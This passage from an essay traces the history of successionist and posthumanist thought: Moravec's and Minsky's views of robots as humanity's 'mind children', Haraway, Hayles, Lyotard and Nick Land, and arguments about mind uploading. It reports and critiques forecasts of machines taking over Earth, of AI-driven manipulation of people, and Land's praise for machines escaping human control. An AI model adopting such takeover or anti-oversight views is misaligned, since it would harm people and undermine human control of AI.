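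The 1993 article ends its story with the Exes, while Earth is still a protected garden. Two years later Moravec told Platt that the machines in space would eventually want the planet for their own purposes, and that he did not think humanity would last long after that. He said the takeover would be "swift and painless", and that the machines might later recreate all of human civilisation as a simulation, out of curiosity about their origins. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

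In 1995 Moravec still expected the same outcome as in 1988, but he now described a long interval before it, with taxes, elections and company law. He also became more interested in how badly people fit the world they have made. In his second book, *Robot* (Moravec, 1998), he captions pictures of a village and of Manhattan with the remark that culture changed "much too fast for our biology to have kept up". *Mind Children* had treated the speed of culture mainly as a reason to expect machines to win, but *Robot* also uses it to explain why people are already uncomfortable.

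He drew two conclusions from this discomfort. In 1993 he thought robots would let people return to a life like that of their tribal ancestors, which suited them. He told Platt that people should speed up their own evolution and also build "robot children" suited to the new conditions. Anyone content with the first remedy, which changes the world to fit people as they are, would have no need to change or replace people.

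### Minsky and the limits of the brain

Marvin Minsky of MIT, who helped found the field of artificial intelligence in the 1950s, had long expected machines to overtake people. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes an earlier statement in which he says it is unreasonable to think machines would become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He was unsure whether people could keep control of such machines, "assuming that we would want to". By 1994, when *Scientific American* published his essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, he had a reason not to worry about control, which was that the robots would be us, or our children.

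Minsky begins with the body. People live much longer on average than they did in ancient Rome, but the longest lives still end at about 115 years. Medicine can replace a worn-out heart because it is a pump. It cannot replace a brain in the same way, because the knowledge in it makes the patient who he is.

Minsky suspects that the brain also has limits, which people would reach even if their bodies lasted. He relies on a review of memory experiments by Thomas Landauer of the telephone research company Bellcore. People in the experiments read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and were later tested on what they remembered. Nobody could keep learning at more than about 2 bits per second. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day would take in 86,400 bits daily, or about three billion in a hundred years, which is less than a compact disc holds. The works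 of Shakespeare come to about 130 million bits, so memorising them would take at least four years.

These figures are less discouraging than they look, because they measure what people could reproduce in tests that Minsky concedes were not much like real life. People also seldom need to memorise Shakespeare's work, because they can look it up. Minsky's other evidence is that Einstein was perhaps no better a scientist than Newton or Archimedes, and that no recent playwright has surpassed Shakespeare. But Einstein could build on Newton's discoveries. Individual brains may have stopped improving long ago, while people together continue to learn more. The limits of individual memory are a good reason to build libraries and computers, but only sometimes a reason to replace the brain.

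Minsky nevertheless expects people to replace the brain. They would first connect new devices to it, perhaps through millions of tiny electrodes in the bundle of nerves that joins its two halves, and later replace every part. Engineers could copy a brain without reproducing every detail, because each part has evolved to work despite small variations in the others. They would need to reproduce only enough of what each part does to have the same important effects on its neighbours. Minsky admits that people who do this will be "making ourselves into machines". When he asks whether machines will replace us, he says it makes little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them", and recommends Moravec's phrase "mind-children".

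In Minsky's essay, the phrase covers two kinds of being. One is a person who has exchanged her brain for a faster one and still remembers her old life, as the woman in the clinic does. The other is a new mind that engineers design from scratch, which Minsky suggests could think a million times faster than ours. His arguments about illness and forgetfulness give people a reason to become the first kind but no reason to want the second, since a designed mind would leave its makers as ill and forgetful as before. The difference between "us" and "them" may be unimportant if everyone becomes a machine, but it matters to someone who is still human when the designed minds arrive.

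Minsky saw that making new minds raised questions that no popular system of ethics had answered, such as how many mind-children there should be, what they should know and who should decide. He did not answer them either. He also polled several audiences about longer life, and at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that lives were already too long. They worried about being bored or outliving their friends, while his scientist friends said they could use several centuries. He found it worrying that so many people were resigned to dying.

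Minsky ends the essay by answering the question in its title: "Yes, but they will be our children." He adds that human minds exist because of the lives and deaths of countless creatures during evolution, and that people must make sure this effort does not end in "meaningless waste". But those creatures were not working towards anything, so it is hard to see how people could owe it to them to build robots. And if human life has value, a future in which people simply go on living would not waste what came before.

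### What robots share with children

The comparison with parenthood fits in some ways. Turing and Good had already proposed teaching machines as one teaches a child, and Moravec applied the idea to a household robot. A robot that kept vacuuming while people were using the room would hear "bad!" a few times and learn to wait until the room was empty. He told Platt that the robots would learn everything they knew from people and their goals would imitate ours.

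Inheritance does not require genes. Adoptive parents pass on a language, a trade and a house, and Moravec himself was a stepfather. It is also normal to take pride in someone who surpasses you, as good teachers often do. Platt noticed that Moravec chuckled like a fond father when recalling his slow robot of 1979.

Shared values are harder to establish. Platt reports the view that robots should keep many human priorities because they will develop from our programming as a child develops from its parents' DNA. But a human child, adopted or not, is born with fears, attachments and a readiness to copy the people around it, which its upbringing then shapes. A robot would have only the motives its engineers managed to give it, so a mistake that would merely spoil a child might leave a robot without anything like kindness.

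Moravec gave a reason to expect the Exes to behave decently. Beings that live for a very long time will remember who cheated them, so a good reputation will be valuable, and he expects them to change their basic principles only rarely. This is a reasonable argument about how powerful machines would treat one another, but they would have little reason to treat people well, because pensioners on Earth would have almost nothing to trade and could do little to an Ex that cheated them.

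Moravec also promised Platt that household robots would love their owners, because the makers of these consumer products would program them to. But he expected the machines that would inherit the solar system to descend mostly from abandoned research stations and from people who had left, and they need not have any household robots among their ancestors. Calling both groups children makes it easy to overlook that the robots programmed to love people were not the ones he expected to inherit the solar system.

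Care for the old is also missing from Moravec's forecast. He expects people to live comfortably by taxing the robots and to need their votes to protect their pensions, rather than relying on the robots' gratitude. Once there are machines that no longer pay the tax, he expects humanity to disappear quickly. He thought the machines would then remember people with the kind of interest we take in the origins of life on Earth, which involves no sense of obligation.

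Moravec told Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. But adults die of age and illness, which their children did not cause, and the children who inherit the world are human. If robots took over as he expected, people who might have lived much longer would die, and no human children would follow them. He might reply that the machines could bring the dead back in a simulation, but the comparison with children does not show whether such a copy would be the same person.

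Parents also usually have some choice about having children, which makes them responsible for them. At the end of *Mind Children*, Moravec says that people can guide evolution if they choose. By 1995 he was telling Platt that people like him were mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, and that progress is "inflicted" on people. He added that they would be free to buy a housecleaning robot or not, but a household that refuses one must still live in a world where robots do all the work. When Platt asked about people who did not love the boulder, Moravec said they would get used to it.

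Moravec reversed the comparison of robots to children in one respect, by putting humans in the child's position. He wrote that companies competing for human customers would study human psychology in increasing detail and manipulate people with small hints and nudges "like adults redirecting toddlers", even though people would still own the companies and write the laws.

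## Critical posthumanism: Hassan, Haraway and Hayles

Moravec could say what people would pass on to their robots because he had a definite idea of what a person is. Scholars in the humanities had begun to question such ideas about a decade before *Mind Children*. They argued that the picture of humans as rational, self-governing minds that happen to own bodies comes from a particular period of European thought, and that people could stop accepting it even if no robot ever surpassed them. Most of these scholars did not want machines to succeed humans, although the British philosopher Nick Land, who shared their distrust of the human subject, looked forward to it.

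### Hassan's question

Tabbi (2024) writes in *Mary Shelley’s Modern and Shelley Jackson’s Postmodern Prometheus* that scholars widely agree the literary critic Ihab Hassan coined the word "posthumanism" in a talk for a symposium on postmodern performance. *Ihab Hassan*, The Georgia Review's list of his work for the magazine, gives the title of the printed version, from Winter 1977, as "Prometheus as Performer: Toward a Posthumanist Culture?" Later writers often drop the question mark.

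Hassan wrote the piece as a masque, a courtly play, for voices named Pretext, Heterotext and the like. In it he announced that five hundred years of humanism may be coming to an end. The French philosopher Michel Foucault had suggested in 1966 that "man" was a recent invention that might soon disappear. Hassan took this to mean the end of one image of human beings, which Descartes and Montaigne had helped to form, and not the extinction of the species.

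The essay treats artificial intelligence as one of the things changing that image. Hassan asked whether it would replace the human brain, correct it or merely extend its powers, and said that nobody knew. He was sure only that thinking machines, down to the simplest calculator, were already changing people's concept of the human. This makes forecasts of when machines will surpass people less important. A calculator doesn't surpass anyone in general intelligence, but once everyone owns one, skill at arithmetic no longer looks like proof of a superior mind.

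Tabbi describes Hassan as highly conflicted about what he was announcing, and Prometheus, who stole fire for humanity and suffered for it, suits that mood. Hassan did not treat "posthuman" and "transhuman" as opposing camps. A year later he published "Toward a Transhumanized Earth" in the same magazine.

### Haraway's cyborg

Donna Haraway, a historian of science who had trained as a biologist, published "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" in the *Socialist Review* in 1985. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline had coined "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", in 1960. Their cyborg was an astronaut whose body engineers would alter with drugs and devices so that he could live in space, an enhancement project much like Bernal's. Haraway kept the word but not the project. She says that people in the late twentieth century are already cyborgs, even without surgery.

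She bases this on the failure of three boundaries. Biologists had largely erased the boundary between humans and animals, since neither tools nor language nor social behaviour convincingly separates them. The boundary between organisms and machines was also breaking down, because older machines could not run or develop themselves and newer ones seemed to do both. "Our machines are disturbingly lively," she writes, "and we ourselves frighteningly inert." Finally, microelectronics had blurred the difference between physical and non-physical things, since the best machines were now tiny and worked by invisible signals. But Haraway points out that women in Asian factories were assembling the chips by hand, so computers seemed immaterial only to people who did not have to make them.

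Haraway used the cyborg to contribute to a dispute among feminists about what women have in common. She thought that nothing about being female naturally binds women, and that those who claimed to have found such a bond had usually described women like themselves. A cyborg has no natural state to return to, so it can stand for people who form alliances by choice. Her example is "women of colour", a name under which women with very different histories organised without claiming a shared nature. Her argument does not require implants, and a programme to improve memory or extend life would add nothing to it.

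Haraway also describes cyborgs as offspring, but she calls them the illegitimate children of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, and expects such children to be unfaithful to their fathers. Moravec hoped that his robots would continue their makers' work, which Haraway would consider the worst thing they could do.

A boundary can matter even if it is hard to draw. It may be impossible to say how many artificial parts would turn a patient into a machine, but a hospital still has duties to a woman with a pacemaker that it does not have to the pacemaker. Haraway's argument is effective against people who use a supposedly natural line to keep others subordinate. It does not show that a future with only robots would be much the same as one with both robots and people, and she never claimed that it would be. In a 2006 interview with the sociologist Nicholas Gane, she said she had stopped using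 the word "posthuman" because enthusiasts of technological enhancement could too easily appropriate it.

### Hayles and the Moravec test

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary theorist with an advanced degree in chemistry, was appalled by a scene in Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon reads a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer, discarding each layer as it goes, and the patient wakes up in a machine with his mind unchanged. Hayles wondered how someone as intelligent as Moravec could believe that a mind would survive such a move intact. *How We Became Posthuman* (Hayles, 1999) tries to answer that question by tracing where the belief came from.

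Hayles starts with Turing's test of 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing proposed that if the judge cannot tell, the machine can think. In her view, the important step comes before the typing starts, when the judge agrees that bodies do not count. She compares the test to a magic trick that depends on the audience accepting something early on. She calls Moravec's scene the "Moravec test" and treats it as the sequel to Turing's. Turing's test was meant to show that machines can do what human minds do, while Moravec's was meant to show that a machine can hold a human consciousness.

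Turing had introduced his game with a different example, in which the judge must tell a man from a woman. His biographer Andrew Hodges considered this a red herring, because a man who imitated a woman successfully would not have proved anything about his sex. Hayles replies that nothing in the paper marks the two cases as different. In her view, the game separates the player's physical body from the one suggested by the words on the screen, and the equipment that joins them has already made the player partly a machine. She also recalls that a court convicted Turing for his homosexuality and put him on hormone treatment, so the state punished him through his body even though he had discussed minds as if bodies did not matter.

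Turing had a more ordinary reason for hiding the players. He did not want a machine to fail for looking like a machine. Orchestras put a screen in front of violinists at auditions for a similar reason, so that the jury judges only the playing, and the screen does not imply that playing requires no body. At the end of the same paper, Turing even suggested that engineers might give a machine the best sense organs money could buy. Hayles is more convincing about what came later. Everyone agrees that sound is what matters in an audition, but researchers who took typed answers as the measure of intelligence assumed, without showing it, that those answers were what mattered.

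### How information lost its body

The middle of Hayles's history covers the mathematics of communication. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a way to measure information by how improbable a message is. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. The result of a fair coin toss, with a probability of one half, carries one bit, and a card drawn from a full pack carries about 5.7 bits. The measure does not depend on the message's medium or meaning, so "heads" carries one bit whatever the toss decides.

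Shannon deliberately left meaning and material out of his definition of information, because a telephone company needs to know how much traffic a line can carry, whatever its customers are saying. At the Macy Conferences, where Wiener, Shannon and others worked out the principles of cybernetics between 1946 and 1953, the British physicist Donald MacKay argued for measuring information by the change a message makes in the person who receives it. This kept the connection with meaning, but it required scientists to measure what was going on inside that person, which nobody knew how to do. Hayles thinks Shannon's definition won largely because it was easier to use.

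From there, she writes, it was "a small step" to imagining information as "a kind of bodiless fluid" that could pass intact from one material to another. Wiener came close to taking that step in 1950, when he wrote that people are patterns that keep themselves going, and that only technical difficulties prevented engineers from sending a human being by telegraph. Hayles calls the underlying mistake the "Platonic backhand". A scientist reasonably simplifies a messy world to get a model, but then treats the model as the reality and the mess as an imperfect copy of it.

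Not everyone in cybernetics agreed. In 1959 Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist, helped to show that a frog's eye responds strongly to small, quick, fly-like objects and hardly at all to large, slow ones. What a frog perceives therefore depends on its kind of body. Maturana and his student Francisco Varela later developed this into a theory of living things as systems that continually produce themselves. Hayles centers the second of the three periods in her history on their work. In the third, artificial life researchers described self-copying programs in a computer's memory as living creatures. Moravec gave his talk on genetic takeover to this circle at Los Alamos in 1987.

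### The self that moves house

Hayles also argues, more surprisingly, that uploading preserves an old idea of the human being, even though it seems to bring the human being to an end. She takes this idea from the Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who found it in Hobbes and Locke. On this view, a person owns himself and his abilities, owes society nothing for them, and is free as long as he does not depend on the will of others. He owns his body in much the way he owns a house.

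Cybernetics should have undermined the idea of the free individual. If a person is a set of feedback loops that run through nerves, tools and other people, it is hard to say where the person ends or which part is in charge. Hayles argues that Wiener saw this and tried to protect the free individual from his own science. In Moravec's scene, she argues, the individual survives intact. He treats his body as property he can choose to leave, and he gains immortality by leaving it.

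This describes Max More very well, because under his principle of Self-Direction each person owns a self that he may redesign. It fits Moravec less well. He expected uploaded minds to exchange so many memories that each person would soon have nothing of his own, and the genetic takeover he predicted does not require any individual to survive. Hayles was right about the scene that shocked her, but Moravec goes on from it to forecast that the liberal self will outlast the body only briefly.

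Her argument also changes the dispute over whether transhumanism continues humanism. Bostrom was proud that it did. Hayles agrees that it does but criticises it for doing so, and the American literary theorist Cary Wolfe later called transhumanism an intensification of humanism. Ettinger announced a break in history, but he was referring to the species. Both descriptions can be correct, because humanism contains an ideal of rational self-rule as well as the belief that human beings are the measure of value. More keeps the ideal and applies it to beings who are no longer human, while a successionist can discard both. Generalising about the whole movement is also risky. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes it as "distinctly schismatic" and notes that Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict some of More's central principles.

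Hayles thought that people who live among computers are already posthuman, since their thinking runs partly through devices and other people. She did not want to go back to being human in the old sense, and thought the remaining question was what kind of posthumans people would be. She dreaded a culture that treats bodies as "fashion accessories rather than the ground of being", and hoped for people who enjoy information technology but accept that they are finite and depend on a complicated material world.

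### What a history can refute

A transhumanist can reply that the history of an idea does not show whether it is true. Babylonian priests recorded the planets because they believed in omens, but later astronomers could still use the records. Similarly, an uploaded patient might still wake up even if Shannon's definition of information was adopted because it was convenient, and even if Moravec found uploading attractive because he had absorbed a seventeenth-century idea of ownership.

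Max More added a more specific reply in a 2013 essay, "The Philosophy of Transhumanism". He says most transhumanists are functionalists about the mind. They believe that a mental state depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, so a mind, unlike a soul, needs some material but no particular one. Moravec's definition of a person refers to the pattern "in my head and body", which would allow engineers to copy glands and nerves as well as the brain. Weiss, in *Posthuman Pleasures*, a review of Hayles's book, describes Moravec's final goal as a mind "completely freed from any body-image". But in a 1992 essay Moravec wrote that transplanted minds would almost always have at least the illusion of a body.

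These replies show that Hayles did not prove uploading impossible. She makes the more modest claim that thought depends for its "specificities" on the body that carries it out, which implies that a mind in a machine would still think, but differently. Moravec, however, imagines a patient who wakes up unchanged. The history weakens that idea somewhat, because it shows that people came to see minds as portable by adopting a useful measure of messages, although no experiment had ever moved a mind. Someone who finds uploading obvious because "the mind is just information" is relying on a word that Shannon defined for telephone lines. The history does not settle whether there are better arguments for uploading.

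Hayles's political criticism hardly depends on the science. Even if uploading worked perfectly, it would still matter that its advocates imagined a person as an owner who could lose only his property, because that would affect what the engineers chose to copy. They might carefully preserve a man's chess openings but leave out the way he relaxes when his daughter leans on him, because they saw it as a mere bodily function.

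Hayles later wrote about GPT-3, a language program that OpenAI released in a test version in July 2020. Her *Inside the Mind of an AI* ranks it among the most powerful and interesting programs of its kind. Such a program poses problems for both sides of the argument. It writes fluent prose without ever having had a body, so verbal skill depends less on having a body than many critics of disembodiment expected. But it learned from sentences written by people with bodies, including sentences about hunger and stairs, so it does not show what thought would be like if no bodies had ever existed.

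### Lyotard and the death of the Sun

"Can Thought Go On Without a Body?", by the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, gives the best reason for wanting thought to leave the body, then makes the task look much harder. It is a dialogue between speakers named He and She, and it appeared in his book *The Inhuman*, whose French edition came out in 1988, the same year as *Mind Children*.

He begins with the death of the Sun, in about 4.5 billion years. Every other death leaves survivors who can mourn it or argue about it, but this one will leave nobody, and he thinks philosophers overlook this when they suppose that their questions have no end. He concludes that the only serious problem is how to keep thought going after the Earth has gone. He compares the body to hardware and thought to software, and suggests that people developing technology are already working, without admitting it, on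 hardware that could survive elsewhere.

He then doubts that present-day computers would be adequate. Following the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, he says that people see each thing against a background, from their own position, and quickly notice that one situation is like another, rather than working through a series of yes-or-no choices. She goes further, arguing that thinking starts from the discomfort of not having found what one is looking for, and that a machine with its data neatly stored does not feel that anything is missing. She also believes that sexual difference leaves each person incomplete, and that the resulting desire helps to drive thought. In her view, a machine that really continued human thinking would have to be capable of suffering.

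Neither speaker says that only flesh could meet this condition. But if engineers met it some other way, they would have made another needy and vulnerable creature, and much of the appeal of leaving the body was to stop being one. The argument's weak point is that She may only be describing how thinking feels to a philosopher. A machine that proved a difficult theorem without discomfort would have done something that mathematicians call thinking. If She refused to call it thinking only because the machine felt no discomfort, She would be winning the argument by definition.

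### Nick Land's machine future

Nick Land (born 1962), who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998, answered Lyotard's question cheerfully, claiming that thought will go on without human bodies and will be better off. In "Circuitries" (1992), later reprinted in *Fanged Noumena*, he writes that "human brains are to thinking what mediaeval villages were to engineering", and expects artificial intelligences to overtake them within decades. "Machinic Desire" (1993) lists Moravec's *Mind Children* among its references, but Land credits capitalism with creating intelligent machines, while Moravec credits engineers.

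Land's argument depends on feedback. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady by turning the heating off when the room gets too warm. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker makes a howl that grows until the equipment reaches its limit. Land thought Wiener and his followers had recognised only these two kinds of feedback, one that stabilises a system and one that grows until it can't continue. He proposed a third kind, a runaway that lasts because the system redesigns itself as it grows. In his account of capitalism, competition makes firms automate, automation makes competition fiercer, and markets gradually "learn to manufacture intelligence". Butler had seen the same pressure on manufacturers in 1872. Land's innovation was to side with the machines and describe human attempts at control as the "Human Security System".

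"Meltdown", a talk Land gave at Warwick in May 1994, lists thresholds in the years 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The next sentence of the talk is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The first gap between the dates is 256 years and each later gap is half as long as the one before, so the series converges on 2012. This is the arithmetic of Good's intelligence explosion, but Land offers no measurement that picks out those years, and anyone can choose dates that fit a curve.

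In the *Aeon* essay *The no-human future*, Vincent Lê (2026) finds one motive behind Land's changes of position, a wish to attack human narcissism. In the late 1980s Land expected revolution to do this. By 1993 he had decided that technology under capitalism would do it more thoroughly, because a superior machine intelligence would show people how limited theirs was. Lê distinguishes this view from the effective accelerationism of the 2020s, whose supporters promise that the machines will serve humanity. In a later passage, quoted in Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026), he describes Land's vision as "something joyous" to Land himself, who was committed to an absolute and inhuman knowledge of reality, to which people could contribute only by getting out of the way.

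Haraway, whom Land quotes, had not drawn that conclusion. She was complaining when she remarked that modern production resembles a dream of cyborg colonisation that makes the old factory discipline "seem idyllic". Land's essay "Meat" (1995) uses her remark to describe capital dissolving the human body, a process he wants to speed up. Land agrees with critical posthumanists that the universe does not revolve around human beings, but this gives people no reason to prefer whatever replaces them. If no human values will last, neither will the value that Land, as a philosopher, places on seeing reality as it is, because that is a rather human value too.

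Reza Negarestani, in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), attacks Land for holding a position that "immunizes itself against reasons". If capital does the thinking and human judgement is only friction, nothing a human says could count against the theory, but for the same reason Land cannot argue for it. Land has distanced himself somewhat from these texts. Pelotas Rios (2025), in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, quotes him as saying that they belong to "another life".

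The British theorist Alex Williams raised an objection closer to Hayles's concerns. In e-flux in 2013, he complained that technology had become "ever more focused on supporting the liberal individual subject" instead of erasing the person, as Land had predicted. For example, firms at the time were selling phones that stored personal details such as their owners' birthdays.

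## Could a mind survive the move to a machine?

Land was content for nothing human to reach the machine future, but many of Moravec's readers hoped to reach it themselves. Their hope depends on whether a person can survive uploading. If not, they would be replaced by the machines rather than merge with them. Uploading could fail because the uploaded mind feels nothing, or because it is fully conscious but a different person.

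### Moravec's surgery

Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, described the operation two years before *Mind Children* made it famous. In the later version, Moravec gives these steps:

1. The patient lies awake under a local anaesthetic, beside a computer that has no program yet.
2. A robot surgeon opens her skull and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on her brain. They map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and pick up the pulses passing between the cells.
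3. From these measurements and a general knowledge of brains, the surgeon writes a program that models this layer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly.
4. The patient presses a button. While she holds it down, electrodes override the living layer and send the program's signals to the rest of her brain. She presses and releases it several times and should notice no difference.
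5. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue, which no longer affects anything.
6. The hand sinks a little deeper and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts the hand out and the old body dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient opens her eyes in a robot body.

In the 1986 version, the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons instead of layers. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the operation would take 27 years at one clump a second. Several surgeons could work at once, though, and the philosophical argument does not depend on speed.

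Moravec also offered gentler methods. A scanner could read the whole brain in one go, or a computer could join the nerve bundle between the two halves of the brain and gradually take over as the brain aged. A patient who disliked both could wear a small computer for most of her life while it learned to imitate her. Once it could fool her friends on the telephone, it would be ready to move into a robot body when she died and take over her affairs.

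Moravec treats these methods as equally good, but the wearable computer, unlike the others, learns only what she says and does. It might reproduce her behavior by a process unlike the one in her head. By Moravec's own definition of a person, it would then be only an excellent impersonator.

### Pattern identity and body identity

He calls that definition pattern identity. A person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body", and the matter that carries them is "mere jelly". He contrasts it with body identity, the view that a person is the stuff of a particular body. If a machine took a traveller apart and rebuilt him elsewhere from new atoms, he would die according to body identity but survive according to pattern identity.

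The usual argument against body identity is that bodies keep replacing their matter. An essay in Nautilus points out that anyone who was simply the matter of her first-grade body would no longer exist. This refutes the view as Moravec states it, but someone can think that bodies matter without caring about particular atoms. An oak replaces much of its matter over a century and is still the same oak, yet nobody would say that an exact copy in another field was that oak. A person might likewise be a living thing that continues through changes of matter, and Moravec has no argument against that.

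Patterns also change, because people learn and forget. Moravec therefore needs the pattern only to change gradually, not to stay the same.

Moravec admitted that pattern identity makes the mind look rather like a soul, since it can leave one body for another. The New Atlantis compares uploading to a voodoo priest's capture of a soul in a doll, and Hayles objected that Moravec treated information as if it needed no body. Moravec also suggested that a person written down in a book might exist in the thoughts of a superintelligent reader, and he wondered whether the person's future experiences might already be implicit in the text even if nobody read it. He stopped short of accepting this last idea, which would have left nobody a reason to undergo uploading surgery, because a pattern that exists as a piece of mathematics cannot die.

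### When the original survives

Suppose the clinic scans a woman called Anna with the quick scanner, and the scan does her no harm. Afterwards, a woman gets up from the couch, and a mind wakes in a computer across the corridor. Both remember Anna's childhood and signing the form.

If Anna is both the woman on the couch and the mind in the computer, then the woman and the mind must be the same person. But the woman can go home while a technician switches off the computer, so they are two. At most one of them can be Anna, and the pattern does not determine which, because both had it when they woke. Kurzweil saw the difficulty in 2005, in a passage that Nautilus quotes: "Am I the original and/or the copy?"

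Most people would say that Anna is the woman on the couch. If she is, it is hard to see how the clinic could have made the upload Anna by killing the woman in another room, since the upload would have had the same memories and come from the same scan either way.

Slow surgery avoids this problem only because the surgeon throws the tissue away. Thomas Hobbes raised the same problem about a ship whose owners replace its planks one by one. If someone keeps the old planks and reassembles them, two ships have a claim to be the original. Likewise, if the surgeon kept the layers of Anna's brain alive and reassembled them, her old brain would have at least as good a claim to be Anna as the computer does.

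Moravec answers that both are Anna, at least at first. He compares a person to the sentence "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books print it. He argues that the copies become different people as their experiences diverge, so destroying one after a year would be murder. Destroying one immediately would lose nothing, since everything Anna might have done is still possible. For the same reason, he thinks a recent backup should comfort someone in danger, and he calls any remaining terror an "evolutionary hangover", like fear of flying.

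The comparison with flying is poor because a nervous passenger misjudges the odds, while the woman on the couch may know exactly what will happen to each copy and still object to being the one who dies. Moravec considers what the world would lose, which is very little. But the woman, unlike a printed sentence, has a point of view from which her own destruction could matter.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave a better answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons dividing a man's brain and putting each half into a new body, with each half able to support his memories and character. If only one transplant worked, most people would say the man had survived. If both worked, he could not be both resulting people, because they would be two. Yet each would be connected to him exactly as the single survivor would have been, and Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure.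 He concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right kind of continuity with a person's memories, intentions and character, whether or not they are the same person. He thought any reliable cause of this continuity would do, including a machine.

On this view, Anna should care about the upload nearly as much as she would care about herself tomorrow, whether or not the upload is her. The objection is that she still dies. In one of Parfit's cases, a man on Earth learns that he has only a few days to live, while a healthy replica of him on Mars will go on to finish his book and love his children. Mind Matters (2025), an opinion site, similarly argues that a person has little reason to upload himself if only his memories continue.

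Parfit would say that this reply assumes too much about ordinary survival. He thought that Anna's survival until tomorrow also consists only of physical and mental continuity, with no further fact that makes the woman who wakes up her. If he is right, the upload lacks nothing important that ordinary survival provides. People who believe in souls, or who think a person is a particular living animal, will believe that there is a further fact and the upload lacks it.

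The continuity Parfit valued comes in degrees, and uploaded people who traded memories as freely as Moravec expected would gradually lose it. Moravec also thought competition would force every immortal to keep changing. He therefore wrote in 1986 that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on human culture alone or with uploaded people.

### Whether the upload would feel anything

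Parfit's answer helps Anna only if the machine contains a mind for her to care about. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the American philosopher John Searle argued that no program could create one. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he produces answers that look like a native speaker's. But he understands no Chinese, and he argued that a computer doesn't either, because it also handles symbols only by their shapes.

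Searle considered a reply that is very close to uploading, in which the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. In response, he imagined the man in the room opening and closing valves on water pipes instead of handling symbols, with one pipe for each connection in that brain. The right answers come out, but Searle could find no understanding in the man or the pipes. He thought that brains produce minds through their particular causal powers, and that a simulation only describes those powers without having them.

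A simulated calculator, however, really does add, because adding depends on structure, whereas getting wet takes water. Searle assumed that understanding is more like the storm. The man at the valves is not good evidence for this, since no single neuron understands Chinese either, and few people have clear intuitions about a system of pipes as complicated as a brain. Moravec's surgery also differs from the storm because the program sends real signals into the patient's living brain, so it is already doing some of the brain's work.

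Searle's argument rules out less than supporters of uploading often think. He denied only that running the right program is enough to produce a mind. He believed that the brain is a machine, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers as the brain would also have a mind.

Moravec had a reply to people like Searle before he left school. Platt reports that when another pupil said no machine could be truly human, Moravec proposed replacing a person's neurons one at a time, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers turned this question into a careful argument in "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. The argument goes:

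1. An electronic part can have all the effects on its neighbours that a nerve cell has, so surgeons could replace a whole brain without changing how it works or what the patient does.
2. Suppose that the finished electronic brain has no experiences.
3. Then, as the surgeons work, the patient's experiences must either vanish at a single replacement or fade gradually.
4. It would be very strange for one cell to make the difference between a full inner life and none.
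5. If they fade, then halfway through the patient sees a dull, washed-out pink while sincerely judging that she sees bright red. Her reasoning and attention are otherwise perfect.
6. It is implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience.
7. The electronic brain therefore probably has experiences like those of the original.

Chalmers's conclusion was about the laws of nature in the actual world, and he did not claim that fading was logically impossible. He used a second argument, about "dancing" qualia, to argue that the experiences would also be of the same kind. A switch, much like Moravec's button, moves the patient back and forth between a piece of her brain and its electronic substitute. If red became blue whenever she used the switch, she would never notice, which Chalmers also thought implausible.

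In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle had described what fading might be like. A patient realises with horror that she is going blind, but hears her own voice telling the doctors that she can see a red object. Chalmers pointed out that her brain is working exactly as before, so nothing in it could account for the new, horrified thought. In his version, she would have to keep believing that she saw perfectly well.

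The best objection is that the patient's judgement that she sees bright red is no evidence of whether her experiences are fading. The surgeons deliberately preserved the processes that produce this judgement, so she would make it either way. Chalmers relies on the fact that healthy, rational people are seldom badly wrong about what they see. But everyone ever observed had a brain made of living cells, and Searle doubts that the link between judging and experiencing holds in other materials. Some people blinded by brain damage do insist that they can see. Chalmers can answer that they have other impairments, whereas his patient has none, so these cases weaken his claim without refuting it.

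Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the electronic brain is conscious, not that it is Anna. A perfect copy of Anna might also be conscious while she is still alive elsewhere.

### What laboratories have copied so far

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, which Moravec conflated. Both match what a brain does, but an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. Moravec's wearable imitator has the same weakness.

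The largest brain map by number of neurons covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Even with artificial intelligence tracing the cells, the work took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail is about a cubic millimetre, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

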